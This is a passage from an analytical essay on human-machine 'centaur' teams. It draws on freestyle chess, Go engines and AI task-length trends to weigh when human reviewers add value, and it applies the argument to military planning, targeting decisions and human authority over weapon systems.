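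Whether a human reviewer helps also depends on the length of the task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's models could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that, measured by how long the work takes a person. The measure commonly used for such comparisons, developed by the testing organisation METR, is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. When half the attempts fail, a reviewer helps as long as they fix failures more often than they spoil successes. This is far easier than improving on an engine that rarely errs, as a centaur must.

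Software may therefore not have a single period of useful joint work that ends on a particular date. People may already add nothing to a five-minute task but still be necessary for one that takes a day, and the boundary moves as the models improve. The task length grew eightfold from March 2025 to March 2026. If that continued, the period of useful joint work at any given length would be short, as Amodei expects. But that period would start later for longer tasks, and nobody knows whether the trend will hold for projects that take months.

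### Centaur chess as a military argument

Defence analysts borrowed the example early. In his 2016 article *Centaur Warfighting*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, argued that armed forces did not have to choose between humans and automation. He thought the best system would combine the two, as in freestyle chess, with machines supplying speed and precision and people supplying judgement about the wider situation. He recognised that this stops working when events move too fast for a person to react or when an enemy cuts the communication link.

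People still make this argument even though the tournament results that inspired it no longer hold. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, use Kasparov's account of centaur chess to support AI in wargames, the simulated conflicts in which officers practise decisions. They want AI agents to suggest plans while people supply context and long-term aims. They also describe how, as engines improved, the human role changed from setting strategy to a kind of "quality control". They don't mention that by 2017 this quality control no longer produced a measurable gain.

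Their better argument, which doesn't depend on that gain, is that senior officers have had similar training and careers and may all overlook the same options. A program that has learned by trial and error in a simulation might suggest some of those options. Go professionals gained something similar from studying with engines. An officer would still have to judge whether a suggestion works outside the simulation, where no equivalent of KataGo can check it.

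Black and Darken report that China's military took AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol as evidence that AI would work in wargaming, and that Chinese developers modeled a system called AlphaWar on a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. American writers who cite centaur chess and Chinese planners who cite AlphaGo, which won without a human partner, both use a game to predict how machines will perform in war.

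### How weapons decisions differ from games

Black and Darken acknowledge that games have fixed rules and known variables, while military scenarios have many more possible starting positions and choices. Some of the differences make a human partner more useful than in chess, and others less useful.

In centaur chess, the human and the engine share the goal of winning, which the rules define. An officer deciding whether to strike has to weigh the military benefit against the risk to civilians, to the unit and to the chances of ending the war, and two competent officers may weigh these differently. A machine can pursue whatever balance its designers give it, but getting better at pursuing that balance doesn't show that it is the right one. Part of the human contribution therefore remains even if the machine makes no technical errors.

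In chess, the human and the engine see the same board, but in war each may have information that the other lacks. An officer may have heard from a local contact that a school has moved into a building, and a targeting system may have detected a vehicle that no person noticed. This favours teams more than chess does, but it also creates a new difficulty, because the officer may have no way to check what the system reports.

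Commanders get much worse feedback than chess engines or centaurs. An engine can play millions of games and learn each result, and a centaur finds out within hours whether an override worked. A commander makes few such decisions and may never learn whether the people in a destroyed vehicle were combatants. Without knowing this, neither the commander nor the machine's developers can estimate how often overrides correct errors and how often they cause them. Simulations provide plenty of feedback, but only on how decisions turn out in the simulation. Berger and colleagues' evidence suggests that these are poor conditions for learning when to trust a machine.

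Planning a military campaign takes weeks, which leaves people more time to investigate than a correspondence player has for a move, while defence against an incoming missile may allow only seconds. Cowen had noticed by 2013 that people added nothing to chess engines in games of a minute or less, and nothing suggests that they would do better in combat at that speed. If chess is any guide, it supports using teams of people and machines for planning, but not in the fastest engagements.

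Adversaries in war also have more options than opponents in a game. The program that beat KataGo could only place stones or pass, yet it found a weakness that years of ordinary play had not revealed. An enemy can disguise targets, feed false data to sensors or attack the computers themselves, and has a strong incentive to look for situations that the system misjudges. Errors that are rare in testing may therefore be common in battle. A person who can recognize such errors could help a great deal, as KataGo's hypothetical partner would have. But an enemy can also deceive people, and this may be easier if those people have learned to rely on the machine.

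### Accuracy and authority

Scharre distinguished three roles for a person in a weapon system. As an operator, the person performs tasks that the machine cannot. As a fail-safe, the person stops the machine when it malfunctions. As a moral agent, the person judges whether using force is right and takes responsibility for it.

The evidence from games is relevant to the human's role as operator and, to some extent, as fail-safe. Freestyle tournaments tested whether people improved an engine's ordinary play, and the attacks on KataGo showed a failure that a person could have stopped. Neither tested moral agency. A centaur decides each move, but a bad move harms nobody, and no one has to justify it to a court. If an engine plays better alone, chess players who leave the decision to it lose only the pleasure of playing.

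Somebody who has moral or legal reasons for wanting a human to decide will therefore not be persuaded by the finding that people make the machine less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly say that augmentation is a useful standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In the hotel review study, whether the AI counts as a success depends on the standard. If a law required a person to make each decision, the AI would be a clear success, because it raised the score from 55% to 69%. If the AI could have decided alone, requiring a person would have meant four fewer correct answers in every hundred.

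Losing some accuracy to keep humans in charge does little harm when the task is detecting fake reviews. In air defence or medicine it could kill people, and those who defend human authority then have to argue that it is worth the lives lost. They can't avoid that argument by citing freestyle chess, because teams of humans and engines were at best slightly more accurate than engines alone, and that advantage did not last.

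A rule that a person must decide does not ensure that anyone exercises judgement. After the PAL/CSS organisers banned automatic play, a player could still copy the engine's first choice on every move. An officer does the same when they approve every target a system proposes because they lack the time to examine it or the information to disagree. The officer is then blamed for a decision over which they had little control.

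Commanders can also hold authority by deciding beforehand where a system may operate, which kinds of target it may attack and when it must stop. They have time to think about these decisions, which concern aims and limits that making a machine more accurate does not settle. Freestyle players had some similar control when they chose their engines and prepared their openings before the game, but only over how to win.
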